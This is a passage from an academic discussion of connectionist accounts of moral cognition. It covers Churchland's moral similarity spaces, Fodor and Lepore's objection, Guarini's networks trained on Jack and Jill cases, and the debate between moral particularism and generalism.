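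When the researchers split the participants into halves and compared the halves' average ratings, they estimated a reliability of 0.99. But individuals agreed much less. The correlation between two students' ratings averaged only 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other, and 9% of the students matched the researchers' intended principle on all ten cases. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *n* people whose ratings correlate at *r* as *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For the 173 students in the first group, this is 173 × 0.29 / (1 + 172 × 0.29) ≈ 0.99. So we should expect high reliability when we average the ratings of many people who agree only a little, and it is little evidence that any two of them share a measure.

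A further analysis bears more directly on Shrader-Frechette's objection. It assumes that everyone uses the same axes but lets each person stretch or shrink them, giving each person her own weights in the distance formula. If someone's ratings had nothing to do with the common axes, her weights would have been close to zero, and nobody's were. The students who picked unintended principles more often also fitted the common map less well. This is some evidence that people share a rough space and weight it differently. But because the analysis assumes shared axes, it can identify a person whose ratings don't fit them but can't show that anyone thinks in terms of them.

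The map is also less informative than it seems. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case per principle, most of the resulting maps were no better than maps of shuffled ratings, and they concluded that the structure came mainly from the closeness of the two cases in each pair. The study supports the claim that people see two cases of unfairness as alike, but gives little support to any particular arrangement of fairness, autonomy and the other principles. Goodman's doubt about such maps was more general. He thought laboratory methods create a measure of similarity at least as much as they discover one, and the researchers here wrote their cases with the five principles in mind.

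Peterson's account also has trouble with cases in which principles conflict. Ross thought that people have to balance competing duties, but a point in a Voronoi region falls under only one principle. Verheyen and Peterson suggest giving each principle several prototypes and drawing the borders once for every combination of one prototype per principle. Two prototypes for each of five principles give 2⁵ = 32 sets of borders. If a case falls in the fairness region in 24 of them, fairness counts as applying to degree 0.75. Verheyen and Peterson admit that this describes the result of balancing but not the balancing itself.

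Borders are also hard to reconcile with the advice to treat like cases alike, because any account that divides a space into regions will treat some near neighbours differently and some distant cases alike. Sam's lie to the intern is only 0.1 from Nadia's lie to Tom but gets a different verdict, while a typical tactful kindness is 0.54 from Nadia's lie and gets the same verdict as hers.

### Different brains, different axes

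So far we have assumed that Nadia and Sam have spaces with the same axes. Churchland's theory gives no reason to expect this, because the axes of an activation space are the units in a layer, and no two brains have the same neurons. Even two copies of a small network, trained from different random starting weights, may use their units differently.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this point against Churchland throughout the 1990s. He had said that two people's concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space, and they asked what makes it the same space. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) compares two people's concepts of Nebraska. One person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Their spaces then have different axes, so no distance is defined between a point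 in one and a point in the other. In another example, two people both use being well read to judge people, but one thinks it matters only for philosophers and the other only for engineers. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to decide how different their concepts of an engineer are.

If they are right, it may make no sense to say that Nadia and Sam have the same prototype of cruelty, or even similar ones. That would also threaten Churchland's account of moral argument, which assumes that people usually appeal to prototypes they share.

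In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), the philosopher Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, whose face networks Churchland had used, proposed a way round the problem. They compare networks by the distances between cases within each one, not by their axes. Suppose Nadia's network has two units and places the manager's joke at (0.9, 0.2), another cruel joke at (0.8, 0.3) and a friendly joke at (0.1, 0.9). Sam's has three units and places the same jokes at (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.5). Compared unit by unit, the two networks look nothing alike. But they arrange the jokes in the same way, because in both the two cruel jokes are 0.14 apart, and the friendly joke is 1.06 from the manager's and 0.92 from the other cruel one.

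Laakso and Cottrell measure the match by listing the distance between every pair of cases in each network and calculating the correlation between the two lists. They tested this on networks trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four codes, which stood in for the sense organs of different species. Three codes gave the light readings in different numerical forms, and the fourth gave only each sample's number in a list ordered by colour.

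Networks that used the same code but started from different random weights had distances that correlated above 0.87. The correlations were above 0.8 for networks that used different codes based on the light readings, and somewhat lower when one network used the list numbers. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the size of the middle layer from one unit to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had very similar arrangements, with an average correlation of 0.93 among networks that used the same code. However, the correlation between networks trained on light readings and those trained on list numbers fell to about 0.3, which the researchers attributed to shorter training.

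Churchland called this work "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. An axis in a space of meanings stands for a property that someone ascribes to things, such as being heavy, whereas an axis in a neural space stands for one neuron's activity. Matching states across brains of different sizes therefore doesn't by itself match thoughts. They imagine two people who agree about how hard, black and heavy rocks are, but one of them also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. The two agree on every axis they share, yet their concepts of a rock are surely different.

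The rock example works better against Churchland's version of the reply than against Laakso and Cottrell's method. Churchland wrote of matching shapes inside a common part of two spaces, whereas Laakso and Cottrell compare distances across the whole of each space. Someone who thinks rocks are alive would presumably place them closer to turtles than other people do, and the method would detect this if turtles were among the cases compared. Its results therefore depend on which cases the researchers choose.

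A matching pattern of distances can also mislead. Suppose that in every lie Nadia and Sam have come across, the victim found out and was upset, and worse lies caused more distress. Nadia's network has learned to respond to the deception and Sam's to the distress. Their distances for all these cases match perfectly, but they will disagree about a lie that nobody discovers. Neuroscientists use similar comparisons to relate brains to artificial networks, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that this kind of problem can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

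Laakso and Cottrell also trained all the colour networks on the same samples with the same labels, an advantage that people lack. The experiment shows that learners who agree about the categories can come to arrange the cases similarly, even if their senses and size differ, but not that people raised on different moral examples will do so.

The student ratings allow a rough comparison between people and the colour networks. Each student rated the similarity of 45 pairs, so we can compare two students by correlating their ratings, as we do with two networks. The average correlation was below 0.3 for the students and above 0.8 for most of the networks. The comparison is unfair to the students, because they rated each pair only once and took a median of 26 minutes over the whole survey. Some of their disagreement must come from carelessness, and asking them to rate the pairs again a week later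 could help estimate how much. Even so, the low correlation gives no reason to assume that two people with similar training share a measure of moral similarity.

### Three ways to disagree

Sam and Nadia may disagree about her answer to Tom because one of them knows more about the case. They would then place it at different points in the same space, and sharing the information may be enough to end the disagreement.

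They may instead agree on where the answer falls but weight the axes differently. If Sam gives deception double weight, he sees the answer as a lie for gain while agreeing with Nadia about what happened. He can't defend his verdict by insisting that the answer really is more like a lie for gain, because that similarity depends on the weight in dispute. He would need some other argument, such as what would happen to the office if people could never believe reassurance.

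A difference in weights also produces a pattern of disagreement across cases. Suppose insincere praise for a colleague's dull holiday photographs sits at (0.4, 0.3). Under equal weights it is 0.54 from "lie for gain" and 0.61 from "tactful kindness", so Nadia classes it with the lies. Under Sam's weights the distances are 0.73 and 0.62, so he classes it with the kindnesses. He is harsher than Nadia about serious deceptions and more lenient about mild ones, because the extra weight increases the distance between a mild deception and a serious one, and between a serious one and a tactful silence. By going through a dozen cases, they could discover this difference even if neither could have described it at the start.

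The hardest disagreements arise when one person's space lacks a distinction that the other's has. Suppose Sam also responds to how far an act treats an adult as unable to cope with the truth, and a third number measures this. His prototype of patronising behaviour is at (0.6, 0.5, 0.9), and he puts Nadia's answer at (0.8, 0.7, 0.9), only 0.28 away. He tells her that she treated Tom like a child. Nadia's space has no such region, so she either thinks he is accusing her of lying for gain or can't make sense of the accusation.

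Sam and Nadia can find out what has gone wrong without comparing their brains. Sam could ask Nadia which is more like her answer to Tom, a friend who changes the subject when a painful topic comes up or a doctor who hides a diagnosis from a competent patient. Nadia picks the friend and Sam picks the doctor. A few more questions like this would show that their distances differ mainly where someone withholds the truth from a person who could have handled it.

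Sam might then teach her the distinction by using the word "patronising", the kind of label that Clark thinks makes a pattern easier to see, and by pointing to cases in which she was patronised herself. If she learns to see it and still thinks she was right to reassure Tom, they will have a new disagreement about how much being patronised matters when the truth would hurt.

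## What did small networks trained on moral cases learn?

Guarini trained an artificial network on moral verdicts and recorded how its hidden units responded to every case, so he could measure its moral space directly. Churchland guessed at the shape of the brain's moral space, and Verheyen and Peterson derived a moral space from students' ratings. Guarini's stated aim in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) was to understand how people reason about ethics, not to build a machine for elder care or the battlefield. He also wanted to test Dancy's suggestion that such networks could learn right from wrong without principles.

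### Jack, Jill and fourteen phrases

In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The description may add motives, consequences or both. There are six possible motives, such as revenge and self-defence, and eight possible consequences, such as the survival of many innocent people. Each name, act, motive and consequence has its own numerical code, for a total of 18 codes.

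*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) gives three example cases. The right answer is −1 (impermissible) when Jill kills Jack to make money and when Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge. It is 1 (permissible) when Jill kills Jack to defend herself and other innocent people and many lives are saved.

The network takes in one phrase at a time, so when it reaches Jill's motive it needs some record of what she did. Guarini therefore used a simple recurrent network with 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 1 output unit and 24 context units. After each phrase, the context units copy the activity of the hidden units, then feed it back to the hidden units with the next phrase. By the last phrase, the pattern in the hidden layer depends on the whole description.

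Guarini tried two ways of training the network. In straight training, the target stays at 0 until the description is complete, then becomes 1 or −1. In subcase training, the network also learns verdicts on the description as it builds up. For example, "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" could have its own target before the network receives the consequences. He found that subcase training was always faster and worked for some networks that straight training could not teach. This makes sense because a single correction at the end of a long description gives little indication of which phrase caused the mistake.

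The 2013 simulations used 59 training cases and 267 test cases, a small sample of what the vocabulary allows. Combining either of the two acts with any selection from the 14 motives and consequences gives 2 × 2¹⁴ = 32,768 descriptions if we ignore which person is which, though many would make little sense.

Neither of Guarini's 2013 papers gives an overall accuracy for the test cases or lists the ones the network got wrong, but he does report one group in full. He trained the network to classify allowing someone to die in order to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. After training on four cases of each kind, it correctly classified all 33 test cases of each kind. This is an easy sort of generalisation, because each test case contained the same two features that had gone with the verdict in training. The network also classified "Jill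 kills Jack" as impermissible, although every training case had included a motive or a consequence. Its results on cases that mixed good and bad motives would be more informative.

### Contrast cases

In his earliest work on these networks, Guarini considered how someone might test and revise verdicts with contrast cases, two cases that differ in one feature. If the verdicts also differ, that feature has to justify the difference, and anyone who thinks it can't should change one of the verdicts. For example, the network classified it as permissible for Jill to let Jack die to escape a burden, but impermissible for her to kill him for the same reason. Someone can keep both verdicts if they think killing is worse than letting die. Otherwise they have to permit both acts or forbid both, and the method doesn't determine which.

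Contrast cases can also suggest that a feature matters even when the verdict stays the same. Guarini imagines a large man stuck in the only exit from a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In the first version they can get out only by killing him, in the second by wounding him gravely, and in the third by asking him to make a little effort. Even if we think all three are permissible, the killing seems much more like the wounding than like the request. Guarini explains this by saying that killing and wounding each count against what the people do, even though the lives saved count for more. If saving lives cancelled the wrongness of killing, it would be hard to see why the first case is so unlike the third.

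People use the method on small numbers of cases, and Guarini thinks they have to. Among 100 cases there are about a million comparisons of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". Checking just 100 of these statements for consistency by trying every combination of true and false would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, steps, and the universe is only about 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Guarini's network cannot use the method unless someone puts the two cases side by side, decides which verdict is mistaken and retrains the network with a new target. The retraining can also change verdicts on other cases. Suppose a much simpler network, with no hidden layer, has learned a weight of −1.5 for killing, 1 for freedom from a burden and −0.3 for acting for money. Killing to escape a burden scores −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so it is impermissible. We then decide that it should score 1. The error is 1.5,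 and with a learning rate of 0.5 both weights rise by 0.75, to −0.75 and 1.75. The case now scores 1. But the score for killing for money while also escaping a burden rises from −0.8 to 0.7, so the network now permits a murder that nobody had reconsidered. A hidden layer could allow the network to give the two cases different verdicts, but only if the murder for money is among the cases used in retraining.

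New concepts are also a problem for Guarini's network. His example is a person who knows that rape and slavery are wrong but has no concept of autonomy. When she acquires it, she may suddenly see that they are alike because each takes away someone's control over their own life. To produce the same change in his network, Guarini would have to add autonomy to the case descriptions and retrain the network on all the relevant cases. He doubts that people learn this way, since they often change their view at once. He suggests that a separate system might extract the new feature from old descriptions and that a few extra training cases might then be enough, but he stresses that this is speculative. Churchland faced the same problem with Nadia's change of mind about clients' phone numbers.

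The network also cannot give a reason. If we ask why Jill may not kill Jack for money, it only outputs a number close to −1. Guarini distinguishes reasons implicit in the weights from reasons that someone states and argues about. He thinks a second system could use the hidden layer's patterns to formulate explicit reasons, and that it might get them wrong, much as people are sometimes surprised by their own reactions to a case. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* mentions, however, a program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that learned from examples and produced a short, usable principle for one narrow area of medical ethics.

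### The map of the hidden layer

The hidden layer's activation space has 24 axes. To find the main patterns in it, Guarini used principal component analysis, which rotates the axes so that the first follows the direction in which the points are most spread out, the second follows the direction of greatest remaining spread, and so on. He then drew each case as a cone in a three-dimensional picture, using the cone's position, width, height, direction and colours to show the first 14 components.

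The first component separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones, with 0 as the border. Cases generally lay further towards the impermissible end the more they involved killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocent people, and further towards the permissible end the more they involved self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden or relief from extreme suffering.

The network did more than separate permissible cases from impermissible ones. Among the permissible cases, those that involved freedom from a burden scored high on the fifth component, as did those in which many innocent lives were saved, and cases with both features scored higher still. Self-defence and relief from extreme suffering followed the same pattern. Self-defence and the suffering of innocents, among other features, also showed up on other components.

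The separation along the first component is less remarkable than it looks, because the output unit can give two cases different verdicts only if they lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary in this space. Beyond this, the analysis shows that permissibility was the largest source of variation among the patterns, and that smaller variations followed recognisable moral features.

In one abortion-like case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Guarini meant this case to represent a difficult pregnancy caused by rape, with Jack as the fetus. The network classified the case as impermissible, as it had learned to do, but by one measure the case lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

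The measure was Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for a cluster's spread. On a single axis, it is the distance from the cluster's average divided by the cluster's standard deviation. Suppose that permissible cases average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and impermissible cases average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A case at 0.4 is 0.6 from the impermissible average and 1.4 from the permissible one. But its Mahalanobis distance is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 from the impermissible cluster and 1.4 ÷ 1 = 1.4 from the permissible one, so it counts as closer to the permissible cases.

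Guarini explains the abortion-like case by supposing that two sets of weights conflict. In the connections leading to the hidden layer, freedom from a burden outweighs killing, while in those from the hidden layer to the output, killing outweighs freedom. He rejects the idea that the network had simply seen more permissible cases involving burdens, because it had seen equal numbers of permissible and impermissible ones. But the result could also arise without conflicting weights, as in the example with a single axis, where the case at 0.4 lies on the impermissible side of the border but is closer to the permissible cluster only because that cluster is more spread out. Guarini could check this by reporting the spread of the two clusters or by repeating the comparison with ordinary distance. He accepts that other measures might give other results, and says he chose this one partly because he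 knew of no research on how people measure the similarity of moral cases.

Whatever its cause, the mismatch suggests a prediction about people. Among those who forbid abortion after rape, people who find it similar to cases they permit may be easier to persuade with Thomson's violinist argument than people who find it similar to murder. Researchers could ask people to rate how alike the cases are, show them the argument a week later, and see whether the ratings predict who changes their mind. If they did, the network would have helped explain how an analogy can change a verdict, which Churchland's account of moral argument describes only in outline.

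### Could the features work only as a whole?

Guarini asked whether the network treats killing and freedom from a burden as separate considerations that push the verdict in opposite directions. The alternative, which he calls ultra holism, is that when the two occur together, they affect the verdict only as a whole.

His first evidence comes from presenting the parts to the network on their own. It classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible. To test freedom from a burden alone, he replaced the verb with a code new to the network, as a kind of blank, and the network classified this description as permissible. But an unfamiliar code isn't blank, because its numbers still pass through the input weights and change the hidden layer. A different code might have produced a different verdict, so trying fifty unfamiliar codes and counting the verdicts would be more convincing.

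He also makes a slip here, writing that freedom from a burden outweighs killing and that the case comes out permissible, although the network had classified every such case as impermissible. The slip doesn't affect his claim about which way each of the two features pushes the verdict, and he gives the correct verdicts afterwards.

Even if each part has an effect when it occurs alone, the parts might merge when they occur together. Guarini uses the map to argue against this. If killing to escape a burden were an indivisible whole, we could not explain why adding killing moves cases towards the impermissible end, why adding freedom from a burden moves them back, or why killings to escape a burden lie nearer to the permissible cases than killings for money do.

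He adds a more general argument about learning. Two cases can be more or less alike only if they have parts or aspects in common. If every case were an indivisible whole, we could at most place them all at equal distances from one another. A new case would then be no closer to any one old case than to another, so a learner could not generalise and would have to store every verdict separately. This is a good argument against ultra holism, though few people hold that view. Dancy's holism is milder, since he thinks a feature can count for or against an act by default, and other features may reverse this.

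Guarini concludes that the weaker kind of contributory principle describes the network best. Under these principles, killing always counts against an act and freedom from a burden always counts in its favor, but how much each counts can vary from case to case and even between layers of the network.

His evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion, because he reports that cases *in general* lie further towards one end the more they have of certain features, whereas a contributory principle requires the feature to push the same way every time. His contrast cases suggest a test, which is to replace "kills" with "allows to die" in each description that contains it and see whether the output ever falls. If it never does, the principle holds for those cases. If it falls in, say, 5% of them, killing has a strong tendency to count against an act but sometimes counts in its favour, which is close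 to what Dancy would expect. Guarini acknowledges that he had not yet analysed whether some features strengthen or weaken the effect of others.

### What 57 units can show

Guarini's network has 57 units, and he says it is almost certainly not how a brain works. He defends simple models because they are precise enough to criticise. A philosopher's claim that moral judgments "fit together" is difficult to test, but anyone can check what a network does with a particular case. A much larger network with the same inputs and verdicts would raise most of the same questions, so the small size is probably not the main weakness.

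The inputs matter more, because nearly every phrase in the vocabulary is morally relevant, and the only obvious exceptions are the names. The network never has to work out which details are relevant, such as Jack's pleading for his life, and which are not, such as the colour of his shirt. As Goodman pointed out, any two things are alike in countless ways. Finding the few that matter may be a learner's hardest job, and Guarini did it before training began. Adding phrases such as "on a Tuesday" would make the test harder. If most of the training cases involving revenge happened to fall on a Tuesday, the network might well learn to associate Tuesdays with wrongdoing.

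Even the choice between "kills" and "allows to die" may contain a moral judgment. Colombo (2024) argues that when people classify an act as doing or allowing harm, they consider factors such as how severe and likely the harm was, what the agent intended and whether she followed a social norm. If that's right, anyone who codes an act as killing has already made part of the assessment that the network is supposed to learn. This matters in Thomson's example, where some people say that unplugging the violinist is letting him die, whereas abortion is killing. The network can't learn to correct that description, because it is part of the coded input.

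Ten years earlier, Guarini had raised a similar problem about the philosopher Paul Thagard's networks, which model moral reasoning. Each unit in these networks stands for a statement, such as a principle or a verdict. The programmer links statements that support or oppose each other, and the network settles on the set of statements that best fits the links. In *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, Guarini (2003) objected that the result depends on how the programmer divides up the statements. For example, suppose we split the principle that an action is right only if it maximises happiness into one principle about keeping promises and another about breaking them. The same verdict then has more links and gains support, although we have added no new reason for it. He also objected that networks with different link strengths could agree on every settled case and disagree about new ones.

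Guarini's own network learns its weights from cases, which removes one arbitrary choice, but his second objection still applies to it. Not counting the connections from the context units, it has 8 × 24 + 24 = 216 weights and only 59 training cases, so very different sets of weights could fit the training verdicts. Networks that start from different random weights might disagree about new cases and arrange them differently. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks ended up with similar arrangements, but they had far more examples and a much simpler task. Training the moral network fifty times from different random weights and comparing the results would show whether its clusters come from the moral cases or from the starting weights of a single run.

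Guarini also chose the verdicts. If killing never counted in favour of an act in the training set, we should expect it to push the trained network towards judging acts impermissible. We could train the same network on verdicts in which a feature counts for an act in some cases and against it in others, as holists think features sometimes do. If it learned these verdicts just as easily, the contributory structure that Guarini found would reflect his training set. If it failed, or needed many more examples, that would be some evidence that learners need features with consistent effects.

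He reports that he couldn't train the network reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units. The moral task may have been hard, or the network may have needed the extra units to remember a description that arrived phrase by phrase. Testing a network that received all the phrases at once could separate the two difficulties, as could testing a points system that adds up a fixed score for each phrase. If the points system got all 326 cases right, the network's success would show very little about moral complexity.

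The simulations show that a network containing no moral sentences can extend verdicts to new combinations of familiar features, and that moral similarity can be a by-product of learning verdicts, as Churchland claims. They give less support to prototypes, because Guarini calculated the cluster averages himself, and the network does not use them to reach its verdicts.

### Later networks and other successors

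Guarini himself seems to have done the closest thing to a replication. Recurrent networks can be prone to order effects, in which the same information leads to different verdicts depending on the order in which it arrives. Suppose that revenge contributes −1 and self-defence contributes 1, and that the earlier phrase loses 20% of its effect when the next one arrives. If revenge comes first, the total is −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, and the verdict is permissible. If self-defence comes first, the total is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the verdict on the same act is impermissible.

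Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compared two networks that classified moral situations, one with order effects and one without. The network with order effects had advantages in learning and coped better with noise (random disturbances). They suggest that the process behind an undesirable bias may also have very desirable effects. This is a reason not to treat every order effect in human judgment as merely a defect, though order effects can still harm people, such as a defendant whose lawyer spoke first.

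Others have built larger or more practical systems, though not by enlarging Guarini's network. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus 2015) uses a program with no neural network, which compares a new moral scenario with stored ones. An earlier version had to match each new case against every stored case, which would be far too slow for a memory as large as a person's. Blass and Forbus tested the program on moral scenarios that are easy to confuse, and explored whether it would do better with generalisations drawn from several cases. This comes much closer than Guarini's work to directly comparing prototypes with exemplars, although it tests a program rather than people.

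Meier, Hein and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, trained an advisory system on clinical cases. They built in three principles (do good, avoid harm and respect the patient's autonomy) and chose input features from the training cases. They say it is difficult to turn the principles into a form a computer can use. The system addresses real dilemmas in hospitals, but its designers, like Guarini when he picked his fourteen phrases, chose which considerations it could use. They made that choice more openly than he did.

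The idea behind contrast cases has lasted better than the network. Computer scientists now use contrast sets, which contain slightly altered versions of test items, to test whether a program has learned the right distinction. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, made such a set for *Moral Stories*, a collection of short texts about moral choices, and found that programs trained on the collection were substantially less accurate on the contrast set. Many of these programs contain language models, and they take ordinary sentences as input instead of eighteen codes. A high score on ordinary test cases can therefore hide failures on slightly altered ones, and Guarini's unreported test results might contain such failures too.

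## Does the theory support moral particularism?

Guarini's network contained no moral sentences, yet it classified cases that were not in its training set, which seems to support Dancy's particularism. But networks bear differently on three questions that people confuse here. The first is whether competent people store principles in their minds. The second is whether any principle of manageable length fits their judgments, stored or not. The third is about moral reasons themselves, for example whether a promise always counts in favour of keeping it.

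Philosophers need not answer these three questions in the same way, and some mix their answers. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny that a finite list of exceptionless principles could specify, in purely descriptive terms, when a moral verdict is justified, but they also argue against the view that reasons change direction from case to case. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think there are such principles and are willing to accept that reasons change direction.

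### Judging without stored principles

Dancy turned to connectionist networks to answer critics who argued that people acquire moral concepts from examples, and that the examples must resemble one another in ways that only a generalist can accept. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he denied that this follows.

Guarini's network shows that Dancy's suggestion that networks could learn right from wrong without principles is reasonable as a claim about how moral knowledge is stored. The network also weakens Marrone's objection, in *A particularistic moral mind* (2021), that Dancy can't explain why people's moral behaviour is so regular. A network with fixed weights gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same description, even though it has no principle to follow. Marrone's other objection, that Dancy neglects the stability that social cooperation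 needs, is stronger, because people who cooperate need shared rules of the kind Clark described.

Dancy needs to claim only that moral judgment would be possible without stored rules. People may still store some, as Nadia did when the director announced the policy on phone numbers.

Generalists reply that a good judge who can tell from an act's ordinary features whether it is wrong must have at least implicit knowledge of regularities that connect those features with wrongness. Dancy himself sets out this reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. A network's weights seem a good example of such implicit knowledge. Guarini (1996), in *Mind, morals, and reasons*, drew a similar conclusion from early research on networks. He argued that moral knowledge is general, but that it isn't useful to think of it as a set of exceptionless rules. The right account would then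 lie between the extremes of generalism and particularism.

Dancy's own account of moral competence also fits prototype theory badly. He compares knowing what cruelty is with knowing how to use the word "and". He thinks it would be a mistake to treat joining two statements as the core meaning of "and" and to understand other uses, such as the one in "two and two make four", by their likeness to it. Competent speakers know a range of contributions the word can make. Similarly, experienced judges know a range of differences that cruelty can make, and Dancy says this range need have no common element and "no limited set of paradigm cases". Churchland, by contrast, thinks people understand a new case by assimilating it to a paradigm. If Churchland is right, people may not need stored principles, but Dancy is wrong about what they have instead.

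Particularists can explain moral learning without networks. Sukristiono's *Debunking Moral Generalism* (2025) has a chapter on moral upbringing that draws on what Dancy and John McDowell say about moral sensibility.

### Reasons that change direction

Dancy's main argument for particularism is holism, and he begins with nonmoral reasons. If something looks red to Nadia, that is normally a reason for her to believe that it is red. But if she knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The appearance no longer supports "red" at all, so it isn't just a weak reason that stronger ones outweigh. Reasons for action can also reverse in this way. A law against something is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private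 life.

Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons behave differently from other reasons, partly because nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones. He also gives moral examples. Someone might promise not to keep her next three promises. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but he doesn't think that makes it any better.

Cecchini (2020), in *Problems for hard moral particularism*, doubts that ordinary reasons are so changeable. He agrees that rain may be a reason for one person to stay in and for another to go for a walk, but he thinks reasons are steadier in tasks that require skill. A star screw is a reason to use a star screwdriver whether you are assembling a table or renovating a kitchen, and boiling water is a reason to add salt and pasta whatever the quantity. The pasta example isn't convincing, since boiling water is no reason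 to add pasta if someone wants tea. His reply about the drug is better. If we say that Nadia's reason is that the thing looks red *in normal conditions*, the reason never changes direction.

Suppose Nadia has promised to help Tom move house. A generalist who wants a reason that always counts in favour of helping might add to the promise that helping isn't immoral, that nobody forced her to promise, and so on. Dancy would say that this confuses a reason with the conditions that allow it to be one. He calls the fact that nobody forced her an enabling condition, not a further reason to help, because the promise would not count without it. He thinks the generalist's long description guarantees only that it contains a reason, and he asks why a reason should need a guarantee.

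The moral philosopher Brad Hooker considers this distinction unnecessary and argues that, even if it is sound, it doesn't entail particularism. He is right about the second point, because a principle can mention enabling conditions, as this one does: "A promise counts in favour of doing what you promised, unless someone forced you to make it or the act is immoral." Under this principle, a promise counts in some cases and not in others, as holism requires. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend generalism, also argue that holism is compatible with principles.

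Tom's stammer provides an example with numbers. Suppose that positive scores mean cruel and negative scores mean affectionate, and that Nadia's reactions to four jokes are these:

| | Joke about parking | Mimicry of the stammer |
|---|---|---|
| Told by the manager | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Told by Tom's sister | −0.2 | −0.7 |

Mimicry makes the manager's joke crueller by 0.7 but the sister's joke more affectionate by 0.5, so the direction of its effect depends on who tells the joke. A short formula still fits all four reactions. Let *m* be 1 for mimicry and 0 otherwise, and let *s* be 1 if the sister tells the joke and 0 otherwise. The score, where higher means crueller, is 0.2 + 0.7*m* − 0.4*s* − 1.2*ms*. The last term matters only when the sister does the mimicking, and it reverses the effect of mimicry.

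A network with a hidden layer could learn these four scores, but it could also learn four scores in which mimicry always counts the same way. It reproduces whatever structure the training verdicts had, so its success in either case is not evidence about how moral reasons work. Networks can show that someone could learn a holistic morality from examples, but not that morality is holistic.

### The pattern argument

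Jackson, Pettit and Smith give the best-known version of the challenge about learning in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). A child hears people apply the word "wrong" to a limited number of acts, and later applies it to new ones much as other people do. She could do this only if the acts had something in common that she could pick up. She must therefore have grasped a pattern, which someone could in principle state.

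One way to resist the pattern argument is to say that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the acts we rightly call wrong have no natural feature in common. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) gives a limited defence of this view against the objection that a word must apply to things because of how they are. The paper therefore disputes a premise of the pattern argument, not just its conclusion.

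Prototype theory only partly supports this defence. Rosch and Mervis showed that people can learn a category whose members share no common feature. But the members of their categories still resembled one another, and in Churchland's theory the members of a category occupy a region of a similarity space, which is a kind of pattern. Someone who explains moral learning by prototypes therefore accepts that people grasp patterns, and can deny only that the patterns are simple.

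Jackson, Pettit and Smith give an example of how descriptive facts lead to moral judgments. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that it saved a life and judge it right. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result and judge it wrong again. Such reversals don't show that any reason has changed direction. If breaking the promise scores −1, saving the life +3 and the later deaths −6, the successive totals are −1, 2 and −4, but the score for each fact stays the same.

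A quicker argument for true principles, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, starts from supervenience, the idea that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If we described the manager's joke completely, including every detail of the room and its history, "Any act exactly like this is wrong" would be a true principle without exceptions. It would also be useless, because it would apply to hardly anything else. A particularist can accept principles of this sort, so the pattern argument counts against particularism only if the pattern is much shorter than a list of all the cases.

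### Why some regularity is needed

Guarini extends his argument against ultra holism to a weaker view he calls extreme holism. On this view, features count separately within a case but have no direction outside it, not even the default direction that Dancy's moderate holism allows.

Suppose Nadia has judged two jokes, one that mocked a stranger's accent and one that a close friend made about a haircut. She now hears a close friend mock an accent. To learn from the earlier cases, she has to take something from each, perhaps that mocking an accent tends to hurt and that friendship tends to soften a joke. If extreme holism is true, features have no such tendencies, and she would need to learn every combination separately.

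Dancy's account of experience avoids this result by holding that earlier cases teach people what to look out for. A feature that mattered in an earlier case may matter in a new one, though it need not. But experience is useful only if it makes some possibilities more likely than others, and this amounts to accepting default tendencies, as Dancy does.

Guarini also doubts that Dancy can explain why similarity comes in degrees. People who argue from analogy treat one case as rather like another and a third as very unlike it. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini treats contributory principles as attempts to put the dimensions of such similarity into words. Degrees of similarity are a problem for anyone who thinks that cases are indivisible wholes, but a much smaller problem for Dancy, because cases can be more or less similar even if a feature counts in opposite directions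 in them. On Nadia's scale, the sister's joke about parking is 0.4 from the manager's joke about parking and 1.1 from his mimicry, although mimicry counts in opposite directions for the two speakers.

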